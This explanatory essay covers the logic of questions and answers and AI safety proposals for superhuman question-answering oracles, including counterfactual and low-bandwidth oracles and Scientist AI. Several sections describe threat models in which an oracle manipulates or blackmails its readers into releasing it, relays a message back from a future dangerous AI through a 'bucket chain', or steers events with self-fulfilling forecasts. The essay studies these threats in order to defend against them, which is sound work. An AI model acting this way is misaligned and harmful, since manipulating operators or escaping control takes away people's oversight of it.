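# How to Question Superhuman AI Advisors So That Their Answers Can Be Understood and Checked

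## What a question asks for: answers, presuppositions and subquestions

An AI advisor, called an oracle in older texts, is an AI system whose only role is to answer questions. Part of its appeal is that people still decide what to do. But when the advisor knows much more than its users, they can no longer judge an answer by comparing it with what they already know. They have to judge it some other way, and how well they can do that depends a good deal on exactly what they asked.

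According to *Semantics of Questions* (Wiśniewski, 2015), logicians have applied formal tools to questions since the 1920s and made most of their progress after 1960. The field is called erotetic logic, from the Greek word for a question. Its founders worked out with some precision what counts as an answer and what a question presupposes. People can use these results when they question superhuman AI advisors.

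Suppose a doctor asks an advisor, "Which of these three drugs is safe for this patient?" Drugs A and C are safe, but drug B would do serious harm. The advisor knows this and the doctor doesn't.

### Interpreting an answer and checking it

The advisor replies, "Drug A is safe." The doctor has to interpret the reply, which means knowing which situations it rules out and which it leaves open. She also has to check it, which means having reasons to accept it that don't depend on trusting the advisor.

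The doctor may be able to understand an answer but not check it, or the reverse. "Drug A is safe" is easy to interpret, but she may have no way to check it, for instance if the danger would come from an interaction that nobody has ever studied. Or the advisor might return a long formula about the patient's blood chemistry, with a proof that the formula follows from the lab results. If a computer confirms the proof, she has excellent grounds for believing the formula but no idea whether it means the patient will survive drug A.

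A single unfamiliar name can keep someone from interpreting an answer. Shan and ten Cate, in *The Partition Semantics of Questions, Syntactically*, point out that "John is going" is a proper answer to "Who is going to the party?" only if it is known who John is. Similarly, "Compound 4417 is safe" is useless to a pharmacy that can't tell which of its three bottles holds it. A superhuman advisor could often give answers with this problem, since its most accurate answer may need distinctions that medicine has no words for yet.

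Theories of questions are mostly about interpreting answers rather than checking them. The closest to an exception is work by the logicians Lennart Åqvist and Jaakko Hintikka, who read a question as a demand for knowledge: "Bring it about that I know which drug is safe." Hintikka called an answer conclusive if it is, in words that Wiśniewski quotes, "a reply which does not require further backing to satisfy the questioner". The backing he had in mind is knowledge of who or what the reply refers to. His definition takes the reply itself as a premise, so it doesn't cover whether the doctor should believe the reply.

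The doctor can use the theory to work out what she would have to check, which depends on the question she asked, but not to find out whether drug A is safe.

### Three definitions of what a question means

The word "question" can mean a sentence, the act of asking, or the thing asked. *Questions*, by Groenendijk and Stokhof, distinguishes these meanings and reserves the word for the thing asked. An advisor receives only the sentence, and one sentence can express several questions. The doctor may want one safe drug to give tonight (the one-drug reading) or the full list of safe drugs for the patient's chart (the full-list reading).

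The definitions below use possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. For the hospital, only the three drugs matter, and each is either safe or unsafe, so there are eight worlds. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, so "Drug A is safe" is a set of four worlds.

One definition identifies a question with the set of its possible answers. Hamblin (1973), in *Questions in Montague English*, wrote that a question "sets up a choice-situation between a set of propositions", which in the hospital example is {A is safe, B is safe, C is safe}. Karttunen (1977), in *Syntax and Semantics of Questions*, kept only the true answers, {A is safe, C is safe}. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument for the change, but one of his reasons matters in a hospital. "The advisor told the nurse which drug is safe" implies that the advisor was right, whereas "The advisor told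 the nurse that drug B is safe" can be accurate even though drug B is unsafe.

The problem is the phrase "possible answers". The advisor might reply "Drug A is safe", "Only drugs A and C are safe", "Some of the older drugs are safe" or "I don't know". Hamblin and Karttunen would count only "Drug A is safe" as a possible answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* objects that neither gives a criterion for including that reply and excluding the rest.

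Ciardelli (2017) also describes a logical problem with this definition in *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions*. Anyone who can answer "Is the patient in the east wing, in the west wing, or in room 12 of the west wing?" can answer "Is the patient in the east wing or in the west wing?", and vice versa. Yet the two questions have different answer sets, so the definition gives them different meanings. Under this definition, joining a question to itself with "and" can also change its meaning. If the answers are a and b, the joined question has a third answer, "a and b".

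Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *Studies on the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, instead treated a question as a partition, which divides all the worlds into cells that don't overlap. Two worlds are in the same cell if the question has the same true complete answer in both, so each cell is one complete answer. "Is drug A safe?" divides the eight worlds into two cells of four. On the full-list reading, the hospital's question divides them into eight cells of one world each, and the true cell is "A and C are safe and B is not".

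This is tidier and gives a clear account of how questions relate to one another, but it assumes that every question has exactly one complete true answer in every world. Ciardelli defines the complete answer in a world as a proposition that is true there and is implied by all and only the true propositions that resolve the question. On the one-drug reading, no such proposition exists when A and C are both safe, because "A is safe" and "C is safe" each resolve the question and neither implies the other. The logician Nuel Belnap called the assumption the unique-answer fallacy. It also fails for questions such as "What is the highest safe dose in milligrams, give or take five?", where many overlapping ranges are all correct.

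Replacing cells with a record of which pairs of worlds share an answer does not fix the problem, as the hospital example shows. (Ciardelli's own version is about which colors Alice likes.) Suppose a lab test establishes that exactly one of the three drugs is dangerous, but not which one. Three worlds are left: A and B safe, B and C safe, or A and C safe. Any two of these worlds have a safe drug in common, so every pair shares an answer. But no drug is safe in all three worlds. A doctor who treated the question as settled and picked a drug at random would harm one patient in three.

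Inquisitive semantics, the most recent of the three approaches, drops answers as the starting point. The meaning of a question is its resolution conditions, that is, what information has to be available for the question to count as resolved. Information is again a set of worlds, those that it leaves open. Write Res(Q) for the collection of information states that resolve question Q. For the one-drug reading:

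- a state s is in Res(Q) if and only if drug A is safe in every world in s, or drug B is, or drug C is.

Res(Q) correctly excludes the lab result. It contains "A is safe", "C is safe", and anything more informative than either. The definition works equally well for the full-list reading, and it agrees with the partition when a question has one complete answer per world.

Conditional questions are harder to analyze under any theory. The doctor asks, "If the patient's kidneys fail, will drug A still be safe?" The natural answers are "If they fail, it will" and "If they fail, it won't". Read as ordinary conditionals, both are true in a world where the kidneys don't fail, so they overlap and can't be cells of a partition. We could use a partition with three cells instead (kidneys fail and A is safe, kidneys fail and A is unsafe, kidneys don't fail), but then "The kidneys won't fail" counts as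 a complete answer like the others. Intuitively, it makes the question moot without answering it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a basic partition theory can't represent this difference.

Inquisitive semantics correctly treats the two conditional answers as answers. In its basic system, which Wiśniewski lays out, a state resolves "if p, then Q?" when every part of the state that establishes p also resolves Q. If the state includes the information that the kidneys won't fail, no part of it establishes that they fail (apart from the empty part, which counts as establishing everything), so the condition holds vacuously and the question counts as resolved. A doctor making contingency plans would disagree, because she has learned nothing about drug A in a patient with failed kidneys.

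Resolution conditions leave out some other things, and Ciardelli acknowledges most of them. "Is drug A safe?" and "Is drug A unsafe?" have the same resolution conditions, although "yes" means opposite things in reply, so a hospital that logs the reply without the question could misread it. The definition also doesn't exclude irrelevant information. "Drug A is safe and the cafeteria closes at six" resolves the question, and Ciardelli holds that semantics alone shouldn't be expected to determine what makes a fitting reply.

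When built from possible worlds, all three definitions share the limitation that matters most for a superhuman advisor. Sets of worlds don't capture an answer's form, which matters for interpreting it. Mathematical truths hold in every world, so if "Can this dosing program ever exceed the limit?" is purely a question about the program's code, it has the same answer in all worlds and counts as resolved before anyone has worked it out. Logically equivalent replies also count as the same reply. Shan and ten Cate give the example "If 2+2=4 then John is friendly, otherwise it is raining", which is equivalent to "John is friendly" under such a theory. If the reply used a true theorem that no doctor could verify in place of 2+2=4, and the safety of drug A in place of John's friendliness, it would resolve the hospital's question in theory, but the doctor would be no closer to knowing the answer.

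### Direct answers, presuppositions and corrections

*The logic of questions and answers* (Belnap and Steel, 1976) defines a direct answer as a statement that "completely, but just completely, answers the question", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A direct answer need not be true. For example, "Drug B is safe" is a direct answer on the one-drug reading, even though relying on it would be dangerous.

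Belnap's analysis separates the alternatives on offer from the request, which fixes how many of them the answer should select and whether it must claim to be complete. The hospital's sentence can carry at least three requests:

- Name one safe drug. There are three direct answers, "A is safe", "B is safe" and "C is safe".
- List all the safe drugs. There are seven direct answers, one for each way of choosing at least one drug, and each adds that the remaining drugs are not safe.
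- Say which single drug is the safe one. There are three direct answers, of the form "A is safe and the other two are not".

They differ in what the doctor has to check. She needs grounds for a claim about only one drug to accept "A is safe", but she needs grounds for claims about all three to accept "A and C are safe and B is not", including the negative claim about B. If she only needs something to give tonight, she may not care about B at all.

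The requests also differ in what they presuppose. Belnap and Steel say that a question presupposes a statement if the statement must be true for the question to have a true direct answer. Equivalently, every direct answer to the question implies the statement. The one-drug and full-list requests presuppose that at least one of the drugs is safe. The single-drug request presupposes that exactly one is. Taken strictly, the doctor's wording, "which of these three drugs *is* safe", suggests the single-drug request. But A and C are both safe, so on that reading her question has no true direct answer, and she has no way of knowing this.

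What the advisor should then give is a corrective answer, one that denies a presupposition: "Two of them are safe." If all three drugs were dangerous, the corrective answer to any of the requests would be "None of them is safe." Belnap and Steel don't count such replies as direct answers, and an advisor that produces only direct answers will name a drug regardless. (Researchers have run experiments on how language models handle false presuppositions.)

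Several other replies fall between answering a question and correcting it. In reply to the one-drug request, "A or B is safe" is a partial answer, in Wiśniewski's terms, because it narrows the choice without settling it. "C is not safe" is an eliminative answer, because it rules out a drug. Neither reply implies the other. The doctor can use both, as long as she doesn't treat either as a complete answer.

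An obvious precaution is to add "or none of them" to the list. In Belnap's terms, this turns a risky question, which might have no true direct answer, into a safe one, which has a true direct answer however things stand. In the partition theory, as Wiśniewski notes, risky questions don't exist, because the cells cover every world and "none of them" automatically gets a cell. That is convenient, but it hides the assumption that the list contained a safe drug, which is what the doctor most needs to notice. For a theory meant to help people question an advisor, keeping presuppositions visible seems worth some untidiness.

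Confirming one presupposition doesn't guarantee that a question has a true direct answer. Suppose the doctor asks, "Is this a bacterial infection that A will cure, or a bacterial infection that B will cure?" She confirms the presupposition that the infection is bacterial, but perhaps neither drug will cure it. She needs a presupposition strong enough to guarantee that some direct answer is true, which Wiśniewski calls a prospective presupposition. Here it is the claim that the infection is bacterial and that A or B will cure it. For a question with a finite list of answers, it amounts to "one of the answers on this list is true", which may be nearly as hard to check as an answer.

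Belnap and Steel call a question that lists its possible answers a whether-question, and one that doesn't a which-question. "Is drug A safe?" is a whether-question. The hospital's sentence begins with "which", but it refers to three named drugs, so on the one-drug reading it works as a whether-question with three alternatives. "Which drug is safe for this patient?", with no list, is a which-question, and its set of answers is open and perhaps infinite.

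A list makes interpreting easier, since the doctor understands every possible direct answer before she asks. But it also limits the direct answers the advisor can give. If a fourth drug, D, would be far better than any of the three, "Give drug D" is not a direct answer to the listed question, nor is it a corrective answer, since it denies nothing that the doctor presupposed. A reply can therefore be direct, true and checked and still be a poor basis for her decision. Lists can also be ambiguous. "Is A, B or C safe?" can be a request to pick one or a yes-or-no question, and if it is read as a yes-or-no question, "Yes" can be a true and complete answer that doesn't tell the doctor which drug is safe.

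Why-questions leave even more unspecified. The doctor's question "Why is drug B unsafe for this patient?" presupposes that B is unsafe. According to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, it is also incomplete until she specifies a contrast. If she wants to know why B is unsafe rather than A and C, the answer will probably concern the drug. If she wants to know why B is unsafe for this patient rather than for others who take it without trouble, the answer will concern the patient. Some why-questions have no answer. If ten people have the same untreated disease and one develops a complication purely by chance, nothing explains why that person did and the other nine didn't, so the right response is to reject the question. An advisor that always gives a reason will give a wrong but probably persuasive one in such cases.

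### When settling one question settles another

One question entails another if whatever resolves the first also resolves the second. In symbols, Q1 entails Q2 when Res(Q1) is contained in Res(Q2). Ciardelli's example is that "What is Alice's phone number?" entails "Does Alice's phone number end with a 6?" For questions that have one complete answer in every world, we can read entailment off a table. Here are the hospital's eight worlds.

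| World | Which of the three are safe? | Is drug A safe? | How many are safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | yes | 3 |
| 2 | A and B | yes | 2 |
| 3 | A and C | yes | 2 |
| 4 | B and C | no | 2 |
| 5 | only A | yes | 1 |
| 6 | only B | no | 1 |
| 7 | only C | no | 1 |
| 8 | none | no | 0 |

One column entails another if any two worlds with the same entry in the first also have the same entry in the second. "Which of the three are safe?" has a different entry in every row, so it entails every other column. "Is drug A safe?" doesn't entail "How many are safe?", because worlds 1 and 2 both have "yes" for the first question but different numbers for the second. "How many are safe?" doesn't entail "Is drug A safe?" either, because worlds 3 and 4 both have two safe drugs, but A is safe only in world 3.

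A subquestion is a question that any complete answer to a larger question settles. "Is drug A safe?" is a subquestion of the full-list question, and so are the same questions about B and C. Together, these three questions also entail the full-list question, so they form a decomposition of it, meaning a set of smaller questions whose answers jointly settle the larger one. In this case, the doctor loses nothing by checking each drug separately and assembling the list herself.

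The one-drug question divides less neatly into subquestions. "Is drug A safe?" is not a subquestion of it, because "C is safe" answers the one-drug question without settling whether A is safe. The doctor can still ask about one drug at a time, since a "yes" answers her question and a "no" rules out a candidate. But suppose that all three drugs are dangerous, and that she asks about A and B, gets a correct "no" each time, and gives the patient C. She may even have checked both answers, but her conclusion that C is safe depended on the presupposition that one of the three had to be, which nobody checked.

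Unstated background beliefs can also determine whether answering one question answers another. Shan and ten Cate define a version of entailment between questions that depends on what the parties already accept. If everyone knows that all the invited guests are going to the party and nobody else is, then "Who got invited?" and "Who is going?" entail each other. Now suppose the hospital accepts that, for a patient like this one, a drug is safe exactly when the liver clears it. Then answering "Which of these drugs does the liver clear?" also settles which drugs are safe, and the laboratory can answer that question without the advisor. If the accepted rule is wrong, the laboratory's answer doesn't establish which drugs are safe, however careful its work. Anyone who replaces a hard question with easier ones therefore has to check both the answers and the rule that connects the questions.

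None of this gives the doctor a reason to believe the advisor. Proposals for supplying one, or for making do without it, fall into four broad views:

- Build the advisor so that it gains nothing from what its answer brings about, and it will have no motive to name one drug over another for the sake of what happens next.
- Ask only for answers that a machine can check, such as proofs in a formal language, so that accepting them doesn't require trusting their source.
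- Break a hard question into parts, and those into further parts, until a person can check each one.
- Train the advisor to report what it knows, including what it knows about things that no doctor or laboratory can observe.

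## The view that the advisor should gain nothing from its answer

Developers commonly train an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it until the scores go up. Suppose the hospital trains its advisor this way. A doctor asks how a patient will do on drug A, waits a week, and scores the forecast by how close it came. An advisor that knows more about drugs will score better, but the scoring also unintentionally rewards forecasts that come true because they change what the staff do. If the advisor forecasts a bad reaction, the nurses may look harder for one, record every headache and stop the drug early. The patient's chart then matches the forecast, which scores as well as one that came true without influencing the staff.

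LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a blunter example. A footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and wants to predict the result correctly can predict a loss and then throw the game.

One response is to set up the advisor so that it gains nothing from what its readers do. The doctor still couldn't check "Drug A is safe" for herself, but she would have some reason to think the advisor hadn't picked the answer for its effect on her.

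### Does an AI system that only answers questions have goals?

An older, cruder idea was that a system that only answers questions needs no goals, and so can't have bad ones. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). Very few of the things a computer could print would be superhuman answers. To find one, the system has to decide what information to gather, which lines of reasoning to follow, and perhaps how to improve its own code. Whether or not we call this a goal, Yudkowsky said, there must be very strong pressure toward a particular result. People overlook this pressure because answering feels effortless. Someone who says "7:30" when asked the time doesn't notice wanting anything, even though he had to turn his head and look at a watch he once went out and bought.

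An advisor that strongly pursues the goal of "questions answered" can also achieve it in ways nobody wanted. In Yudkowsky's example, it fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions.

Yudkowsky also considered two standard fixes. One is to seal the system in a box, but it would still talk to its operators, and a superhuman system might be able to manipulate them. The other is to give it the goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers, with an infinite penalty for any other effect. But a computer's spinning hard drive moves objects outside the room by a minute distance, and chaotic physics can magnify that. Every option therefore carries the infinite penalty, so the goal no longer favors one action over another. He thought that getting an oracle to answer questions in the way its programmers meant was a large unsolved problem in itself, though he didn't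 conclude that building one was impossible.

He remarked that an oracle will warn you that an answer would make you lose something you value only if it weighs consequences roughly as you do, and he asked why such an oracle would need you to pose the questions. The remark counts against the disinterested advisor too, because an advisor that gains nothing from the patient's recovery also gains nothing from volunteering that drug D would be better than all three drugs on the doctor's list.

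Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, answered Yudkowsky's side in 2012 by distinguishing tools from agents. In a passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he says that Google Maps plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximize.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky seem to have been partly arguing about different things. A route planner does search hard, so it does optimize, as Yudkowsky would insist. But it ranks routes by travel time, not by what the driver will do after looking at the screen. Karnofsky's example shows that a system can search powerfully for answers without ranking them by their effect on the reader, but it doesn't show that this will stay true however people train the system. If a company adjusted its route planner to make its predicted arrival times more accurate, sending every driver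 down the same slow, predictable road would be an improvement by that measure.

In the same year, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviewed ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". Later designers disagree about how much of Yudkowsky's argument to accept. Some assume that the oracle has goals, even hostile ones, and try to make influence useless for achieving them. Scientist AI, described below, is instead an attempt to train a system that has no preferences about outcomes.

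### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

As a deliberate worst case, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes an oracle that is arbitrarily intelligent and picks whatever output earns it the most reward. At least one possible output, e, would get its readers to release the oracle, perhaps by trickery or blackmail, and a released oracle gets the highest possible reward. Under any ordinary reward scheme, the oracle therefore outputs e. The operators could make e pointless by switching the oracle off before anyone reads the output, but then no output earns any reward, so the oracle has no reason to tell the truth either.

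Their counterfactual oracle gets around this with a random draw:

1. The asker names a quantity F that people can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle outputs a number, o.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. Erasure (the event E) has a small probability.
4. If the draw spares the answer, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read o.
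5. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits, measures F, and rewards the oracle according to how close o came.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule. That means a score whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is a common choice.

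To see what the oracle will do, write out its expected reward. It is the probability of erasure times the expected score given erasure, and with squared error that expected score is

−Var(F | E) − (E[F | E] − o)²

The oracle can't affect the variance term, because nobody reads o when erasure happens. It does best by setting o to E[F | E], the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer, which makes the second term zero. Outputting e gains it nothing, because people read e only after they have shut the oracle down with zero reward. When nobody reads e, it persuades no one and is a bad forecast.

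The asker may have typed "What will the share price be?", but the advisor is rewarded for answering "What will the share price be if nobody reads this answer?" Her sentence could express several questions, and the scoring procedure determines which one counts, which may not be the one she meant.

The asker can ask many questions at once by adding up their scores, or can ask which value is most likely and how likely it is. The design can't handle a question whose answer the automated system has no way of scoring. For example, Armstrong and O'Rourke mention the question of whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is informative only if somebody tries the treatment when erasure happens.

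Drug B would do serious harm. To give the oracle an incentive to forecast that harm, our hospital must be prepared, on the rare occasions when its answer is erased, to give a patient the drug without having read the warning. Lowering the probability of erasure makes this rarer, but also leaves fewer scored answers for the oracle to learn from.

If an answer is erased, the doctor also must not put the same question to a second oracle. Someone would then be reading an oracle's answer even when the first answer was erased, and the first oracle's forecast would reflect that. Two hospitals that ran separate oracles on the same question, each with its own random draw, would have the same problem.

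The design depends mainly on the assumptions that the oracle cares only about the reward for the current question and that it cannot fool the automated scorer. If a system is clever enough to deceive any human, it isn't obvious why a scoring machine would be safe from it, especially since the design forbids people to look at what the machine receives.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a toy problem with 26 invented companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i. If people do see it, the profit becomes 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network had to forecast the profits and learned only from erased answers. Its error on erased answers went to zero, but its error on the answers that people read did not. For example, if a company would have made 6, the network forecasts 6, people react, and the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6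 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true after people read it, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the counterfactual oracle is not rewarded for giving it.

### Letting the advisor choose from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits the oracle to a list of permitted outputs. The operators include only outputs that they are satisfied could not lead to the oracle's release. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no", and it is hard to see how either word could persuade anyone to do anything.

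Choosing one of eight options conveys three bits, because three yes-or-no choices are enough to pick out any option (2³ = 8). The hospital's full-list question has eight possible answers, counting "none of them", so its answer takes exactly three bits, and the oracle can't add an explanation or a plea. For questions that need freer replies, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message, which nobody knows, and permitting only shorter messages.

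This is what Belnap and Steel call a whether-question, one that lists its own answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that the list "partially defines the question" and that the reward defines the rest, which is close to Belnap's division of a question into alternatives and a request. Suppose L is a list of companies and the operators want to know which company's shares will do best over the next week. They can use the reward

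R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. With eight companies, naming the best earns 1, naming the second best earns 6/7 and naming the worst earns 0. If the operators ranked the companies from worst to best instead, the same list would express a different question.

The operators don't have to state the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what the operators want, so people could use it for goals that they would recognize only on seeing them. But this weakens some of the protection that the list provides, because an oracle rewarded for satisfying its judges can gain by manipulating them.

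Because people read its answers, a low-bandwidth oracle can still gain from self-fulfilling ones, but only those on its list. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want questions that are "top answer preserving". They test for this by adding a blank reply to the list. A question passes if the best answer when the oracle leaves the reply blank is still the best when it gives an answer. Suppose one company's shares are about to rise by 10% and no other's by more than 2%. If being named by the oracle adds one percentage point to a company's rise, the question passes. If it adds twenty, the oracle can earn the full reward by naming any company, because its answer largely determines the outcome.

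Some questions, such as which of many research projects deserves funding, have answers that nobody can grade even afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the project the oracle names and one chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The comparison can be entirely subjective.

The design is hard to scale to longer answers. Say the operators trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 replies, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. But two halves that are harmless separately can be harmful together. If nobody can grade the first half before seeing the second, each oracle may do best by supplying part of a message that gets them both released. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions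 for this design break down into small subquestions, so that someone can verify each answer before asking the next.

### What a contest for good questions turned up

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to either kind of oracle. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* lists the winners. The contest was small and had one judge, and the questions couldn't be tested because no oracle existed. The results are therefore evidence of what ingenious people could think of, but don't tell us whether the questions would work.

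The best entries for the counterfactual oracle asked it what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Wei Dai, who won that prize, suggested asking for the highest-rated posts that an AI alignment forum would publish over some coming period. If the answer is erased, the researchers write their posts as usual and an automated system compares the oracle's versions with the real ones. If it isn't, they can read the predicted posts early. The question suits the design because the oracle predicts what happens when nobody reads its answer, and the asker wants to know what people would write in that case. The same condition is a drawback when asking about a share price, because an asker who reads the answer isn't in the world it describes.

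Two people shared the prize for the low-bandwidth oracle, Dai for using it to predict crime and William_S for using it to critique plans. That oracle takes only whether-questions, which come with a list of possible answers. An entry that asked which global risk people are neglecting didn't qualify because it had no such list.

Armstrong also gave $150 to an entrant called cousin_it for finding a flaw in the whole scheme, the "bucket chain". Suppose the oracle predicts a message that people will write next week. Those people may themselves consult an oracle about the week after, and so on. If the answers keep being erased and a dangerous AI system arises years from now, it could write a message that each oracle in turn passes back until it reaches today's reader. This could happen even if every oracle only aims to predict accurately. The flaw appears when forecasts cover overlapping periods,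 so one remedy is to stop using oracles after an erasure until the period covered by the erased forecast has ended.

### Scientist AI: training a system that has no stake

Armstrong and O'Rourke begin with a finished and possibly hostile system and ask how to ensure that it gains nothing by influencing people. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, instead propose training the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences about outcomes. They trace such preferences to current training, in which language models learn to imitate human text, which is full of human aims, and developers then reward them for outputs that human evaluators like. The central component of their alternative, Scientist AI, is the Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements.

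In this proposal, a program would rewrite every source before training to separate what someone said from what is true. For example, the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 meters per second squared. The training data would state only that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proved statements would be included as plain facts.

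This alone would produce a model that is good at predicting what people say. So whenever the data record that someone asserted x, the training procedure must also consider "x is true" as a possible explanation for the assertion, and the Predictor must give that explanation a probability. If a thousand doctors independently report that a drug causes rashes, the simplest explanation is usually that it does. Bengio and colleagues expect such factual explanations to prevail because one fact can account for many separate reports, but they call this an assumption that needs testing.

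To ask a question, the user submits a statement and gets back the probability that it is true. LawZero, the research organization behind the proposal, gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with the output 0.05. This format makes "Is drug A safe?" visibly different from "Would most doctors say that drug A is safe?", which helps users who want to know whether the drug is safe and worry about being told only what most doctors would say.

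The answer is also easier to interpret, because the user wrote the statement herself. But she can't learn from a probability alone what is wrong with her statement. If the doctor submits "Drug A is the only safe one of the three," a well-calibrated Predictor would return a low number, and she couldn't tell from it whether A is dangerous or C is safe too. The design also includes an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate. The system can show these to the user along with the probability, which might help.

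The central requirement, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance, is that nothing in the training procedure may reward, penalize or select a Predictor because of what would happen after people read its answers. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities you get by starting from a broad prior and updating on a fixed set of data. If developers later observe what a prediction led to, they can add that to the data for a future training run as a fact about the world, but they can't use it to grade the Predictor that made the prediction. The Predictor may still forecast consequences when someone asks about them.

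Finally, a surrounding program, the Scaffold, controls which answers are released. It queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the user gets the answer and if she doesn't. If releasing the answer raises the risk too much, the user gets the output "noprediction". In LawZero's example, someone submits the statement that certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps will work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure will lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds the 55% figure. The complete system therefore does take consequences into account, but in a program that people wrote and can inspect.

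LawZero says the result would not be a sycophant, a schemer or a saint. The Predictor can estimate whether an action violates a moral principle without caring about the principle. Yudkowsky's point about values still holds, since people have to supply them through the list of harms and the threshold.

### The argument that training won't produce a dangerous Predictor

Even if honest prediction is the target, training might land on something else. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of this, given certain assumptions. They fix a harmful event H, such as the system's escape from human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with the Scaffold's safeguard in place, raises the log-odds of H by more than a set amount compared with releasing no predictions at all. (Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability.) Then at every stage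 of training

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

All the Predictors that random initialization could produce can be sorted into narrow bands by how far their answers are from the target overall. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. If R_shell is at most one in a billion and C_bad is at most a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

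The proof takes a few lines, and Bengio and colleagues say the theorem is just algebra once you assume that C_bad exists. The theorem's value depends on whether the two numbers are small.

They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm takes many errors that fit together. In their example, the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and H is severe harm to many users who started out healthy. Causing H might take 100 misjudged replies for each of 100 users, or 10,000 errors, each judging an unsafe reply safe. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C_bad to be small because a consequence-invariant training procedure gives no signal toward H, so training could favor dangerous Predictors only by accident.

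That enormous exponent comes almost entirely from assuming that errors are independent, and Bengio and colleagues present the calculation only as a rough heuristic to convey scale. A neural network's errors on similar questions tend to have common causes. A single mistaken idea about how people come to harm gradually could make all 10,000 replies look safe. Such shared errors don't refute the theorem, but they suggest that R_shell could be far larger than the example implies, and nobody can compute it directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't establish the claim.

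The argument needs several other things to hold:

- A program can reliably rewrite training text into claims and facts. Bengio and colleagues say what such a program must achieve but don't provide one.
- The Predictor takes factual statements to mean what people mean by them.
- Nobody has rigged the prior or the data to steer events.
- A Predictor that matched the Bayesian posterior exactly would be safe enough with the safeguard in place.
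- Withholding an answer is the cautious choice. In a hospital it often isn't.

They also set aside human misuse, honest mistakes due to missing data, interactions between several Predictors, and agents that people build on top of one. They say that they only partly address the problem of getting a system to reveal what it knows. (There is also an impossibility theorem about training for honesty, which belongs with the question of what judging answers can achieve.)

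### Questions whose answer changes the outcome

A Predictor can be perfectly accurate and still steer events. Bengio and colleagues describe a counter that moves one step left or right each turn. The probability that it moves right is whatever the Predictor announces, as long as that lies between 1/4 and 3/4, so any forecast in this range is correct. If the Predictor announces 3/4 whenever the counter is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above 5, the counter drifts to 5 and stays near it, yet the forecasts pass every test of accuracy.

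The formal version of consequence-invariance is meant to exclude this. Roughly, if the prior treats two futures symmetrically, the Predictor must do so too. Left and right are symmetric here, so if the Predictor pulls the counter toward +5 on one side, it must pull equally toward −5 on the other. It therefore can't drive the counter to +5 from everywhere. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition still allows the Predictor to hold the counter at 0, since swapping left and right leaves 0 unchanged.

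*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives a more familiar example. A founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will see the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money comes in. Suppose that announcing 0.1 makes 0.1 the true probability, and likewise for 0.8 and 0.9. (The 0.8 is unstable, because announcing a slightly lower number makes the true probability slightly lower still, and repeatedly announcing the resulting probability brings it down to 0.1.) Which number should the oracle give?

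The theories of questions set out earlier don't help much here, because they assume the facts are settled before the answer arrives. "The probability is 0.9" is true if the oracle answers 0.9 and false if it answers 0.1. The question seems to presuppose exactly one correct probability. If so, it is badly posed, though the founder could not easily have noticed.

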